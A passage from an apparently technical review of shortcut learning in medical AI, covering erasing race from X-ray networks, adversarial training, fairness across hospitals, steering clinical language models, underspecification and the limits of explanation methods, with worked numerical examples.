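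Resampling did not close the gap for fluid around the lungs. The network detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. It also produced fewer false alarms for Black patients, so its scores for them were lower whether or not they had fluid. A network that used race as a clue would produce this pattern, because fluid was less common among the Black patients in the training data (33%, against 41%). Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that race was the cause, and they note that errors in the labels could have the same effect.

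One of their arguments against a learned bias is weaker than it looks. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, showed much the same gaps on the Stanford images, which they take as a sign that the test images caused the gaps. But fluid was less common among Black patients in Boston too (16%, against 27%), so both networks could have learned the same shortcut.

The best evidence that networks use demographic information comes from comparing many of them. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the task, the attribute, the training method and the settings. They measured how well race, sex or age could be read from each network, and how much its rate of missed disease differed between groups. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 for race in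 networks that detect fluid, and 0.82 for age in those that predict "no finding". *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* had already proposed this kind of correlation as a test for shortcuts.

A correlation across networks is better evidence than reading race from a single network, but it can arise in other ways. A training setting that makes a network encode more about age might also make it less accurate for young patients, with neither causing the other. A more direct test is to remove the attribute from a network and see whether its diagnoses change.

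### Erasing a direction

Linear erasure does this without changing the image. It has four steps:

1. Run images from both groups through the finished network and record the internal numbers h for each patient.
2. Find a direction that separates the groups. The simplest choice is the difference between the two group averages.
3. Divide that direction by its length, which gives a direction v of length 1.
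4. For every patient from then on, replace h by h − (v·h)v before the last layer makes the diagnosis.

The product v·h, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far h extends along v. Step 4 subtracts the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

Here is an invented example with two internal numbers and four patients. The averages are (3, 4) for the Black patients and (−3, −4) for the White patients. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

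| Patient | h | v·h | h after erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (Black) | (11, −2) | 5 | (8, −6) |
| B (Black) | (−5, 10) | 5 | (−8, 6) |
| C (White) | (1, −7) | −5 | (4, −3) |
| D (White) | (−7, −1) | −5 | (−4, 3) |

Before erasure, every patient's race can be read from v·h. After erasure, v·h is zero for every patient, and both groups have a mean of (0, 0). No weighted sum of the two numbers can rank Black patients above White patients more often than chance.

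Race can still be recovered. The Black patients are now 10 units from the origin and the White patients 5, so adding the squares of each patient's two numbers separates the groups perfectly. A small neural network can make this separation, although a weighted sum of the two numbers can't.

Erasure also depends on finding the right direction. If the developer's search had returned (0, 1), which points roughly the same way as v, erasing it would have set each patient's second number to zero and left the first unchanged. The first numbers are 11 and −5 for the Black patients, and 1 and −7 for the White patients. Ranking by them puts the Black patient higher in three of the four Black-White pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. The developer could also find and erase a second direction, but in this example that would set all the numbers to zero and remove any information about disease too.

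If the last layer computes a disease score d·h, erasure subtracts (v·h)(d·v) from it. When d and v are at right angles, d·v is zero and no diagnosis changes. When d is (1, 0), A's score falls from 11 to 8 and C's rises from 1 to 4. The developer wants this change if the difference between the groups was a shortcut. The geometry is the same if more of the Black patients really were ill, but then erasure has removed part of a correct diagnosis.

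### Little change in accuracy, and race still readable

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested a similar method on six networks and ten X-ray findings. They subtracted from each patient's internal numbers the part that a linear formula could predict from the patient's race. This gives the same result as projection in the example above, and it requires each patient's race to be known. They then trained a new linear classifier for each finding and measured how much AUROC had dropped. They did the same for 23 other attributes, two of which are shown in the table.

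| Attribute | AUROC for reading it from the network | Average drop in AUROC for findings after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The attributes that were easiest to read from the model mattered least to its predictions. Heart failure mattered about twelve times as much as race, which makes sense because it causes fluid buildup and an enlarged heart, both of which doctors look for on an X-ray. This supports Glocker and colleagues' view that how well a model encodes an attribute is a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

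A nonlinear reader could still recover race after the removal, as expected from the squared distances in the example. Its AUROC was 0.91, higher than the linear reader's 0.83 before the removal. Kim and colleagues therefore claim only that the classifiers made little linear use of race. They also tried a nonlinear form of erasure on five attributes, and race and sex again mattered least.

The figure of 0.0015 probably underestimates how much the original classifiers relied on race. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, and it could put more weight on anything correlated with race. Feature ablation can mislead for the same reason. AUROC can also miss the kind of harm that Glocker and colleagues found. If a network lowers every Black patient's score by two points, the ranking within each group stays the same, but more Black patients who are ill fall below the alert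 threshold.

Kim and colleagues found large differences in AUROC between racial groups, averaging 0.069. Removing race together with the heart conditions correlated with it didn't narrow these differences, which varied with how common each finding was in each group.

### Training against a second classifier

Adversarial training, the principle behind the method that Bissoto and colleagues tried on seven skin-photograph cues, tries to prevent the network from encoding the attribute in the first place. A second classifier learns to predict the attribute from the same internal numbers as the diagnosis, while the layers that produce those numbers adjust their weights to minimise

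disease error − λ × attribute error.

Because of the minus sign, training changes those layers to make the attribute harder to predict, and λ sets how much weight this gets relative to the diagnosis. Unlike projection, adversarial training isn't limited to one direction, since the second classifier can be nonlinear. But it requires retraining the network, and it protects only against classifiers about as good as the one used in training.

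Müller and Berens compared it with other methods in their 2026 benchmark, using patient sex as the unwanted attribute. They chose Stanford X-rays so that sex matched the presence or absence of fluid in 95% of the training images, then tested the networks on the ordinary test images and on a set where the link was reversed. They also tried to predict sex from the numbers the networks used for the diagnosis, with 50% accuracy being chance. For the networks that split the representation into two parts, they measured the dependence between the parts using distance correlation or mutual information.

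| Training | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, link reversed | Accuracy of reading sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalanced data | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced data | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Split by distance correlation, rebalanced data | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Split by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

In the second and third rows, sex was about equally readable from both networks, but the adversarial one still relied on it heavily and the rebalanced one hardly did. Rebalancing had broken the link between sex and disease in the training data, so the information about sex that the network encoded was of little use for predicting disease. Removing most of the remaining information about sex, as in the last two rows, added just 0.01 to the AUROC. Splitting also had mixed results without rebalancing.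 Distance correlation alone scored 0.49 on the reversed test, barely better than ordinary training.

Müller and Berens prefer the combination of rebalancing and distance correlation, which did well on all three of their datasets and trained quickly. On the eye scans, it scored 0.98 on the reversed test, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone would have done nearly as well.

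The last two rows are evidence against the idea that demographic information is impossible to remove. If training can keep it out of the numbers that determine the diagnosis, nobody has to find it in the image. But these networks had only two such numbers, which left little room for demographic information. Larger representations would be a harder test, and so would race, which the benchmark didn't include.

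### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Most of Yang and colleagues' networks used a method meant to make them fairer, and at the Boston hospital these methods worked. In ordinary networks that detected enlarged hearts, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Adversarial training closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC, and so did a method that focuses on whichever group currently has the largest error.

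Even in Boston, networks with fairer error rates for "no finding" had larger differences between groups in *calibration*, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. The correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.64 for race and −0.85 for age. Some of this tradeoff is unavoidable, because when a disease is more common in one group, a useful but imperfect model generally can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration.

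Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections, in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. For fairness across age groups in detecting fluid, the correlation between Boston and the other collections was 0.98. For fairness across combined groups of sex and race in detecting collapsed lungs, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

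One network, trained at Stanford without any correction, wrongly classified ill men and ill women there as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. The hospital could not have predicted this gap from anything measured at Stanford.

Yang and colleagues compared eight ways for a developer with data from only one hospital to choose a network, using 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network from which the attribute was hardest to predict led to smaller gaps between groups in the outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the developer's own hospital. Adversarial training did better on average than the other training methods.

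This may be compatible with the evidence that encoding matters little. A network could be fair at one hospital because two errors, such as a racial shortcut and a difference in image quality, happen to cancel there, and they may no longer cancel at the next hospital. A network that encodes less about race has less of a shortcut to go wrong. Encoding would then be a weak sign of present harm but a reasonable sign of future risk.

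The evidence on race is thin because only the Boston and Stanford collections record it, which limits the results to two hospitals. The results for sex and age cover more. Yang and colleagues warn that forcing error rates to be equal can make a model worse for every group, and that some attributes should inform a diagnosis, as sex does for breast cancer.

### Where a shortcut resides

Projection edits one layer, so it would help to know whether a shortcut is confined to one layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied this with non-medical images, including photographs of faces in which gender predicted hair colour. They divided each network into six blocks of layers, trained some blocks on data with the shortcut and the others on data without it, and then measured the error on clean images.

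No single block accounted for the whole effect. Watermarks entered the representation in earlier blocks than gender did, and the location also varied with the type of network. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that a repair aimed at particular layers has to be designed for each dataset and network.

Their other results are more encouraging for repair. In the fine-tuned networks with the strongest shortcuts, training just the last block on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the added error, even though all the earlier blocks had learned from data with the shortcut. Training the early blocks on clean data and the last block on the shortcut data removed at least 82%. So a strong shortcut needed both early layers that encode the cue and a last layer that relies on it. This fits the rebalanced X-ray network, which encoded sex but made little use of it. But the blocks were trained at the same time,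 so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could get the same result by replacing the last layer of a finished network.

### Language models that read clinical notes

The discharge summaries a language model reads usually state the patient's gender, and often their race. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) cites earlier work in which, in 37% of cases, changing only the gender or race affected whether GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first.

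Sakib and colleagues measured the problem in a smaller model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, using hospital discharge summaries and 16 diseases for which gender shouldn't matter. They asked the model twice whether each patient had the disease, describing the patient once as male and once as female. The answer changed for 9.7% of the summaries for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. The summary stayed the same, so where it contained "he" or "she", one of the two prompts contradicted it, which may explain some of the changes.

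Several methods edit such a model from the inside. Ahsan and colleagues (2025), whose work Sakib and colleagues summarise, located gender information in language models used for healthcare and patched it. Steering, which is roughly the opposite of erasure, adds a direction to the model's internal numbers while it answers. The developer finds this direction by running pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and averaging the difference in those numbers. A refinement adds the direction only when a separate classifier detects bias. All of these methods need examples built around a known feature. The two steering methods did very little on the discharge summaries. One fixed 3 more answers than it spoiled, and the other fixed 19 more than it spoiled.

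Sakib and colleagues' own method needs neither retraining nor knowledge of the feature. It applies the model's final read-out step to the internal numbers at every layer, which gives a provisional answer at each depth. The *margin* is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The method compares the margin at an early layer, where the model first settles on an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

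- If the two margins have opposite signs, it leaves the answer alone.
- If they agree and the margin has grown by more than a set amount, it pushes the answer towards the early preference.
- If they agree on "yes" but the margin hasn't grown enough, it pushes towards "no".
- If they agree on "no" and the margin hasn't grown enough, it leaves the answer alone.

At the setting the researchers report for LLaMA, the push is as large as the early margin. Suppose the margin rises from 2 to 3.5, but the model then starts to write "no", with a margin of −1.2. (This can happen because the layer readings come from the end of the prompt.) The push of 2 raises the margin to 0.8, and the answer becomes "yes". If the margin had risen only from 2 to 2.2, the push would be −2, which could turn a hesitant "yes" into a "no".

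On the 16 diseases, this fixed 17.7% of the wrong answers and spoiled 1.3% of the right ones. The model had far more right answers than wrong ones to begin with, so even 1.3% of them was a sizable number. Given the reported net gain of 201 answers, the method must have fixed roughly 400 and spoiled roughly 200. That was still much better than changing the prompt. Telling the model to rely on clinical findings alone caused a net loss of 126 answers, and asking it to reason step by step caused a net loss of 6,206.

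The share of summaries where the answer depended on the stated gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. The largest drops were for hypertension (53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (35.1% to 21.5%). For two diseases, high triglycerides and poor circulation in the leg veins, the share rose by more than three percentage points. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and only 4.9% of those that didn't, so it seems to act specifically on the shortcut, even though no one had specified the shortcut.

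The correction also worked on a different cue. When the model used a patient's social history to determine whether the patient used drugs, removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of its answers before the correction and 16.8% after it. Two other language models of similar size also gained more right answers than they lost on the 16 diseases.

Leaving some answers alone was essential. When Sakib and colleagues corrected every answer, the method made 6.4% of the correct "yes" answers wrong, up from 0.1%, and each of those errors missed a disease the model had originally detected in a patient. The researchers didn't test race, or any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

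## Running the training and the explanation again

Researchers have tried to repair a model by deleting the hour of a blood test and retraining. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

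In these records, kidney injury is about equally common at all hours. But doctors diagnose it from creatinine, and staff take most creatinine samples between midnight and noon, so an evening sample again suggests that someone was worried. Kidney injury accompanied 5.4% of creatinine samples taken between 6 a.m. and noon, and 9.2% of those taken between 6 p.m. and midnight.

The researchers removed the time stamp and trained a new network. It scored 0.368 on a version of AUPRC adjusted for how common the injury is, compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for 15 networks trained with the time stamp, so removing it did not reduce performance. However, a classifier attached to the new network could still predict the quarter of the day with 85% accuracy, presumably from which tests the patient had had.

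As the race experiments showed, a network may carry information it doesn't use. D'Amour and colleagues don't report how the retrained network behaves when the link between the hour and the tests changes, so it's unclear whether removing the time stamp made the network less dependent on the time of day.

### Equal scores, different models

Suppose a hospital's data have two columns: N is 1 if the blood sample was taken at night, and S is 1 if the night shift took it. In the old records N and S are always equal, and night samples should add 2 points to the risk score. A model can add those points with 2N, 2S, N + S or 5N − 3S, and no test on the old records can tell these apart. Then a member of the day shift stays late and takes a sample at night, so N is 1 and S is 0. The four models now add 2, 0, 1 and 5 points.

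D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on test data similar to the training data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights, can affect which model it returns.

They found this in simple models too. They built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using one genetic variant from each of 129 clusters of closely correlated variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. On 14,898 people with other ancestry, the models' errors varied much more, and a model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135).

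The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks' AUROCs varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on those from the four familiar types. Two networks with nearly identical calibration on the familiar types had clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten networks for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more than chance would explain for one of the darker skin types, but the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

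They also tested the kidney networks by shifting each patient's records to another time of day and removing blood tests that aren't needed to diagnose kidney injury. Scores fell by only one or two points out of 100, but which patients' decisions changed depended largely on the seed. When they moved early-morning records to the afternoon, one network changed its decision at 1,794 points in patients' stays, and another that differed only in its seed did so at 1,970. Only 526 of these points were the same. Both totals are small shares of the more than 300,000 creatinine samples from those hours.

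In the pneumonia data, the asthma shortcut made predictions on the test set more accurate, so any good training procedure would tend to learn it again from the same records. But if a procedure is underspecified, a model without the shortcut could score just as well, and retraining might produce one by luck. A developer can improve the odds by adding a requirement that rules out the shortcut, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that this need not reduce accuracy. They also warn that the result of a test for the shortcut applies only to the model tested. A hospital that retrains has to test again, even if it changed only the random seed.

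### One shortcut replacing another

Requiring a model to avoid one shortcut can make it rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with pictures of cars. The model had to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, 95% of the cars had a matching background and, independently, 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

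One of the repairs they tested resampled the training images until a cue no longer predicted the type of car. The table shows accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data, and the change in percentage points when cues pointed to the wrong answer.

| Cue that the researchers balanced | Accuracy, usual mix | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
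| Neither | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the background stopped the model from using it as a shortcut but more than tripled the damage from a misleading object. Someone who checked only the background would have called the repair a complete success. The repair did halve the loss on images where both cues were wrong, while balancing the object alone hardly reduced it.

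Balancing both cues dealt with both shortcuts but greatly reduced accuracy, probably because it left very few images to train on. Another method that used labels for both cues kept accuracy at 89.0%, with no drop larger than 2.2 points. So the problem can be solved when someone has labelled every cue. The second and third rows match the situation of a hospital that has labelled the chest drains in its X-rays but not the scanners.

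Some methods are meant to identify the shortcuts from what a network learns early in training. They had the same problem, because the network learned the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background 82.6% of the time. After two passes, they matched the background only 71.2% of the time and matched the object more often than before. One method weakened the background shortcut and strengthened the object shortcut when it used the network's answers from after the first pass, and did the reverse when it used those from after the second.

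These pictures are artificial, and medical cues are rarely as strong or as independent of each other. But Li and colleagues found similar trade-offs in ordinary photographs. A network trained to rely less on texture relied more on a watermark that appears in many pictures of cardboard boxes.

A shortcut can also keep a network from learning the real signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small network and an artificial task. Each example has many inputs, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither predicts the label alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly all examples.

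The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, so little error remains from which to learn the real rule. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the rest. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule if the shortcut weren't there.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's result counts against Caruana's advice to train with the suspect feature and then delete it. In their network, deleting the shortcut after training would leave almost nothing, while retraining without it would let the network learn the real rule. However, their proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When a fixed share of examples contradicts the shortcut, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually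 learns the rule too, in a separate group of units, while keeping the shortcut. In that case, deleting the shortcut after training might work.

### Retraining that cost almost nothing

A study of court decisions is more encouraging about retraining. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) predicted whether claims at the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed. Their models used short case summaries that a language model had extracted from the written judgments. Judges write these judgments after deciding the case, so the summaries can leak the result through phrases such as "claimant failed to".

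The best model used counts of 5,000 three-word phrases, 200 of which a language model marked as leaks. The researchers then tested the best model on 1,128 claims using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes.

| Model | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 62.27 |
| Original, with leaks masked only in the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the leaks | 61.62 |
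| Trained on the leaks alone | 56.07 |

The leaks were nearly enough to predict the outcome by themselves, but the model still worked without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that the model can extract real legal signals once the leaks are removed.

The scores are equally consistent with the retrained model having found other leaks. The list of 200 was rough. When two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with one of them on 67% and with the other on 53%. One of the supposed leaks, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the name of a type of claim, which is known before the hearing. If the list includes phrases that aren't leaks, it has probably missed some that are. Watson and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance dropped when the model used documents from before the judgment, though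 those documents may also have lacked relevant facts.

The study is relevant to medicine because discharge summaries resemble these judgments, in that doctors write them once they know the diagnosis. It shows that removing a strong shortcut need not ruin a model's accuracy, which is a useful reply to a developer who refuses to remove one. But, as with the kidney network, a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the remaining information is legitimate. And a hospital can't count on having other good information to fall back on, as the sepsis model without orders showed.

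### Two columns with the same information

Explanation methods have the same problem as retraining when features overlap. Suppose the four models that add 2 points for a night sample each score a patient whose N and S are both 1. A simple explanation method replaces a feature with 0 and records how far the score falls.

| Model | Fall without N | Fall without S | Fall without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
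| 2N | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| N + S | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2S | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5N − 3S | 5 | −3 | 2 |

All four models depend equally on the sample having come from the night, as the last column shows, but the importance of N can be anywhere from 0 to 5. Suppose the old model was 2N and a developer adds a training penalty on N's importance, like those that researchers tried on skin patches. Training can then move the weight from N to S. In the second explanation, N has an importance of 0, but every patient in the old records gets the same score as before.

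Importance can also be spread across so many columns that none of them stands out. If ten columns agree and split the importance evenly, each gets 0.2, so a single weak sign worth 0.3 would rank above all ten.

The result also depends on the substitute value. If the method replaces N with its likely value given the patient's other features, it infers a 1 from S and puts back the value it removed. The fall is then 0 for both N and S in all four models, so each column looks irrelevant unless the analyst removes them together.

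### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The example assumes that somebody is already looking at N. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help when nobody suspects a particular cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

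To find out which networks had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images that each network had put in other classes and counted how often the network's answer changed to the class with the cue. This test didn't rely on explanations. A network counted as flawed if its answer changed this way more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue.

Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most, revealed the tag in flawed networks if the image contained it, but they were poor at revealing the blur. They also highlighted the tag to some extent in sound networks that ignored it. A hospital could therefore repair its model successfully and still see the old cue highlighted.

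On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. This evidence is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests, because for three of the four heat-map methods, the maps from flawed and sound networks resembled each other only weakly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures such differences another way and concludes, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But a hospital usually has no sound network to compare with its own, and no one would know to suspect a tag just because a map looked different.

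Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
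| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea that the user has named, such as "stripes".)

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people a little more wary of the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. The study used dog breeds rather than medical images. Doctors might notice things on an X-ray that these participants wouldn't, but they might also miss a blur.

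Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but includes few direct tests. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026), a review, states that popular methods such as Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME often fail to reveal spurious features, but it reports no new experiments. The 2025 skin-cancer results, in which a low importance score didn't mean that a repair had worked, are stronger evidence.

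### What remove-and-retrain measures

Researchers who want to know whether an explanation is right often use a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It combines both kinds of running again:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image by importance.
2. Remove a share of the top-ranked pixels, say 30%, from the training and test images.
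3. Train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat this with several starting points and with larger shares.

If accuracy falls steeply, the method is considered good at finding important pixels. The network is retrained because blanking pixels without retraining can lower accuracy simply by making the images unlike those it was trained on.

But ROAR has the same weakness as feature ablation. It measures whether the rest of the image can replace the missing information, not whether the original network used it. The 2018 paper acknowledges that if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that because ROAR tests a series of new models, its results reveal more about the dataset than about any particular model.

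Images contain a lot of redundant information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small colour photographs. For three explanation methods, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. ROAR can't show whether those methods picked unimportant pixels or the neighbouring pixels filled in for the missing ones.

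This also makes it easy to raise a map's score without improving the explanation. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished heat maps without using the network or the data. Such changes can't add information about how the network works, yet they often improved the ROAR score. Song and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the test towards blurry maps. Blurry maps probably score better because they lead to whole patches being removed, while speckled maps leave neighbouring pixels from which a new network can infer the missing ones. The same effect appeared in the 2021 paper, where smoothing the maps changed their scores.

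ROAR can still be the right test for a repair, because a hospital deciding whether to drop the hour of a blood test from its model needs to know whether other information can replace it.

### Reading a clean second explanation

Suppose a hospital retrains its X-ray network to ignore a tag, and new heat maps highlight nothing where the tag is. The hospital can then say that this method, with these settings and on these images, did not detect reliance on the tag.

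Whether a clean map after retraining is good evidence of a repair depends on how the hospital ran the method. With the same settings, the method should have highlighted the tag in the old network, since a method that missed it before the repair can't show that anything has changed. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected cue and explaining the class that the cue points to. If the hospital has erased the tag from its test images, the map would look clean where the tag had been, whatever the network had learned.

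The hospital can't conclude that the network has stopped using the information the tag carried. If the tag identified the emergency department, the network may now identify the department from the image's contrast, and the heat map might show that influence as faint highlighting across the lungs, where a doctor would expect highlighting. Removing the tag and the contrast cue together would expose this, as removing N and S together did, but somebody would have to think of the contrast first.

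## Tests that would show a repair worked

A model may still use the information the old cue carried even if a heat map no longer highlights that cue. To find out, a hospital has to test the model's predictions on suitable patients. The seven tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest, starting with old records and ending with patients in current care. The exception is reading the cue from the model's internal representation, which is the weakest test but comes later because it leads into a stronger one that tries to bring the shortcut back.

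The hospital should decide beforehand which results would count as failure, since almost any result can be explained away afterwards.

### Patients for whom the shortcut is wrong

Suppose a network has learned to detect chest drains instead of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) that doctors treat with them. The hospital divides its test X-rays by label and by cue, which gives four groups, and calculates the accuracy in each. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the four:

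worst-group accuracy = min over all (y, a) of accuracy(y, a),

where y is the label and a says whether the cue is present. The table shows an invented test.

| Group | X-rays | Correct before repair | Correct after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 8 (40%) | 15 (75%) |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 50 | 20 (40%) | 40 (80%) |
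| No pneumothorax, no drain | 850 | 833 (98%) | 808 (95%) |
| All | 1,000 | 937 (93.7%) | 931 (93.1%) |

The repair raises worst-group accuracy from 40% to 75% but slightly lowers overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would reject it.

A model can also do badly on a group for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. For example, a pneumothorax without a drain may be smaller and harder to see. A good result from a small group is imprecise, so if the model gets 15 of 20 cases right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. How the hospital forms the groups matters too. With the kidney equation, grouping patients by measured filtration produced an error that did not appear when they were grouped by estimated filtration.

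### Changing only the cue

A more precise test is to change the cue in a patient's data, keep everything else the same, and compare the predictions before and after. Age and severity can't explain a difference, because both predictions are for the same patient.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this test for networks that classify text. Their main example is a non-medical task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" is much more common in contradictions, but a given network may not rely on it. To find out, one language model rewrites the sentences without the suspect pattern, a short program confirms the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is intact. The researchers then measure how far the network's probability of "contradiction" falls. They count a pattern as used only if the average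 fall is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum.

The test confirmed that the network BERT used nine of ten suspect patterns and that another, RoBERTa, used six, although both had trained on the same text. In networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative, the test found no suspect pattern in use, and trying to remove the patterns anyway didn't help. A hospital therefore can't conclude that its model uses a shortcut just because its records contain a correlation, or that the model is free of the shortcut because a test didn't find it in another model.

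If changing the cue changes the prediction, the model may still depend on the cue, or traces of the editing may be affecting the prediction. Making a similar edit where it should not affect the prediction helps distinguish these explanations. DeGrave and colleagues did this by comparing swapped X-ray markers with swapped random patches. If the prediction does not change, the model does not use the cue in that form, though it may get the same information from elsewhere in the image.

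### Reading the cue and reviving the shortcut

The experiments on race showed that a network can encode something without using it, so if a new classifier can read the cue from a network's internal numbers, that is only weak evidence that the network uses the cue. It is more reassuring if the classifier can't read the cue, but a better classifier might still succeed.

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, described a stronger test in July. It amplifies whatever trace of the cue remains inside the network and checks whether the old errors come back. The tester needs access to the network's internal numbers, and a set of examples with both the correct label and the cue recorded. The test has four steps:

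1. **Estimate the direction.** Within one class, such as benign moles, average the internal numbers of the images with the cue and of those without it, then subtract one average from the other. Working within a class keeps the difference between benign and malignant mostly out of the result. As a further precaution, Lu and Ji halve any part of the numbers that lies along the difference between classes. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction u.
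2. **Check the direction.** Skip the class if images with and without the cue overlap too much along u, or if there are fewer than 20 of either.
3. **Amplify it.** For each test image, measure how far its numbers h lie from the class average μ along u, and add twice that amount: h′ = h + 2 × [u·(h − μ)] × u.
4. **Apply the original classifier.** Feed h′ to the network's own last layer, unchanged, and see whether worst-group accuracy falls and the new errors follow the cue.

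The last step separates this test from reading. In an invented example, a benign mole with ink beside it has the internal numbers (2, 3). The average for benign moles is (1, 2), and the ink direction is (1, 0). The mole lies 1 unit from the average along that direction, so amplifying adds 2 to its first number and gives (4, 3). Two repaired networks produce these same numbers but have different last layers, and both diagnose melanoma when the score is above zero.

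| Last layer | Score before | Score after amplifying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number − second number | −1 (benign) | +1 (melanoma) |
| 2 − second number | −1 (benign) | −1 (benign) |

Both networks diagnose the mole correctly, and anyone could decode the presence of ink equally well from either, but only one still has the connection that turns ink into a diagnosis of melanoma.

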